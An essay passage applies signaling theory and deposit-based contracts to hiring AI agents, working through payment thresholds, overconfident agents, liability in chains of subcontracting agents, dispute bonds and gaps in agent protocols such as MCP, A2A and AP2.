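A credential works only while it is harder for a weak agent to get than for a strong one. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for contract work, when language models removed most of the effort of tailoring a written proposal to each job. Employers had been willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their proposals, but they were no longer willing to pay that premium after language models arrived.

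Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from these data and used it to simulate hiring when written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Both figures are simulated, but the fall in what employers would pay comes directly from the data.

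An AI agent can write a tailored proposal with almost no effort, so the engineer should give it no credit for the length or polish of its plan. She can still learn something from the parts she can verify, such as whether the plan lists the right files or includes a dependency she hadn't mentioned.

### Contracts that make the agent decline

Sellers of used cars can also reassure buyers with a warranty, which Rauba and colleagues describe as a costly signal. A warranty costs the seller of a good car little, because the car seldom breaks down. The engineer could similarly ask the operator to put up a deposit before the work starts.

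Suppose she replaces the flat fee with a payment of 3 for a success and a charge of 7, taken from the deposit, for a failure. Ignoring the cost of computing, the agent expects to earn

3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7.

This is positive only if p is above 0.7. An agent that knows its chance of success will therefore accept the tasks she wants it to take and decline the rest, without her having to ask how confident it is. In general, the agent accepts when its chance of success is above charge / (charge + payment).

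With these amounts, she ends up with 7 from every task the agent accepts, because a success is worth 10 and costs her 3, while a failure brings her 7 in compensation. She does the hard tasks herself and gets 6 from each, so she averages 6.5. She can do better with a payment of 1.5 and a charge of 3.5, which have the same threshold. The agent then earns 1 on average from an easy task, as much as it did from the flat fee, and would lose 2 on average if it accepted a hard one. She averages 7, the full value of a truthful report.

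An outside benefit lowers the threshold more when the stakes are smaller. If winning a task brings the operator another benefit worth 0.5, such as training data, the threshold falls to 0.65 under the larger stakes and 0.6 under the smaller ones. Very small deposits may discourage spam, but they barely test competence. Tomašev and colleagues give an illustrative bid in which an agent estimates the cost of a job at $5 and stakes 50 cents. If the agent had no running costs and lost both the payment and the stake when it failed, it could expect to gain by taking the job at any chance of success above 9%.

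### Who bears the loss

An overconfident agent defeats the purpose of the contract. If it sincerely believes it has a 75% chance of succeeding at each of the engineer's hard tasks, it expects to earn 0.5 per task under the larger stakes, so it accepts them all and loses an average of 4 per task. Models similarly accepted losing contracts in the nine-contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues because they overestimated their chances of success. The engineer still gets her 7 from each hard task if the operator pays the full charge and the failure does no further damage. If each failure also breaks something that costs her 5 to repair, her average on these tasks drops to 3.5, below the 6 she would have earned by doing them herself.

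Like a charge for an inaccurate report, a lost deposit improves the agent's later decisions only if the loss falls on someone who can change them, usually the operator. For example, if the operator's records show that tasks the agent rated 75% likely to succeed do so only 30% of the time, the operator can correct the agent's estimates before the agent uses them to decide whether to accept a task. If an insurer or reseller pays instead, or the operator treats the losses as a marketing expense, the agent will go on accepting the same tasks.

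Recovering a loss takes more steps when agents hire other agents. According to *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time produces a correct result only about 61% of the time, if their failures are independent. Even if an agent should accept the engineer's contract when doing the work itself, it should therefore decline when it plans to pass the work down such a chain. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, the engineer holds the agent she hired responsible for the whole job, and that agent seeks compensation from its subcontractor. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

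Deposits also give the engineer a reason to lie. If she reports a successful task as a failure, she saves the payment of 3 and collects the deposit of 7, and she still has the feature. Tomašev and colleagues would require her to post a matching bond before disputing a result, and would send unresolved disputes to a panel of human experts or AI agents. If she forfeits a bond of 7 when the panel rules against her, a false complaint is profitable on average only if the panel wrongly sides with her more than 41% of the time. Panels might well err that often on matters of taste, but they should err far less often when the contract specifies which software tests the feature must pass.

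Tomašev and colleagues found little support for such contracts in the protocols they reviewed in February 2026. MCP has no mechanism for liability or reputation, and A2A has no standard place to attach proof that a task is complete. AP2, a payment protocol for agents, lets a principal sign an authorization that caps an agent's spending, but it can't hold money back until someone has verified the work. An engineer who wants a deposit would have to arrange it outside these protocols.
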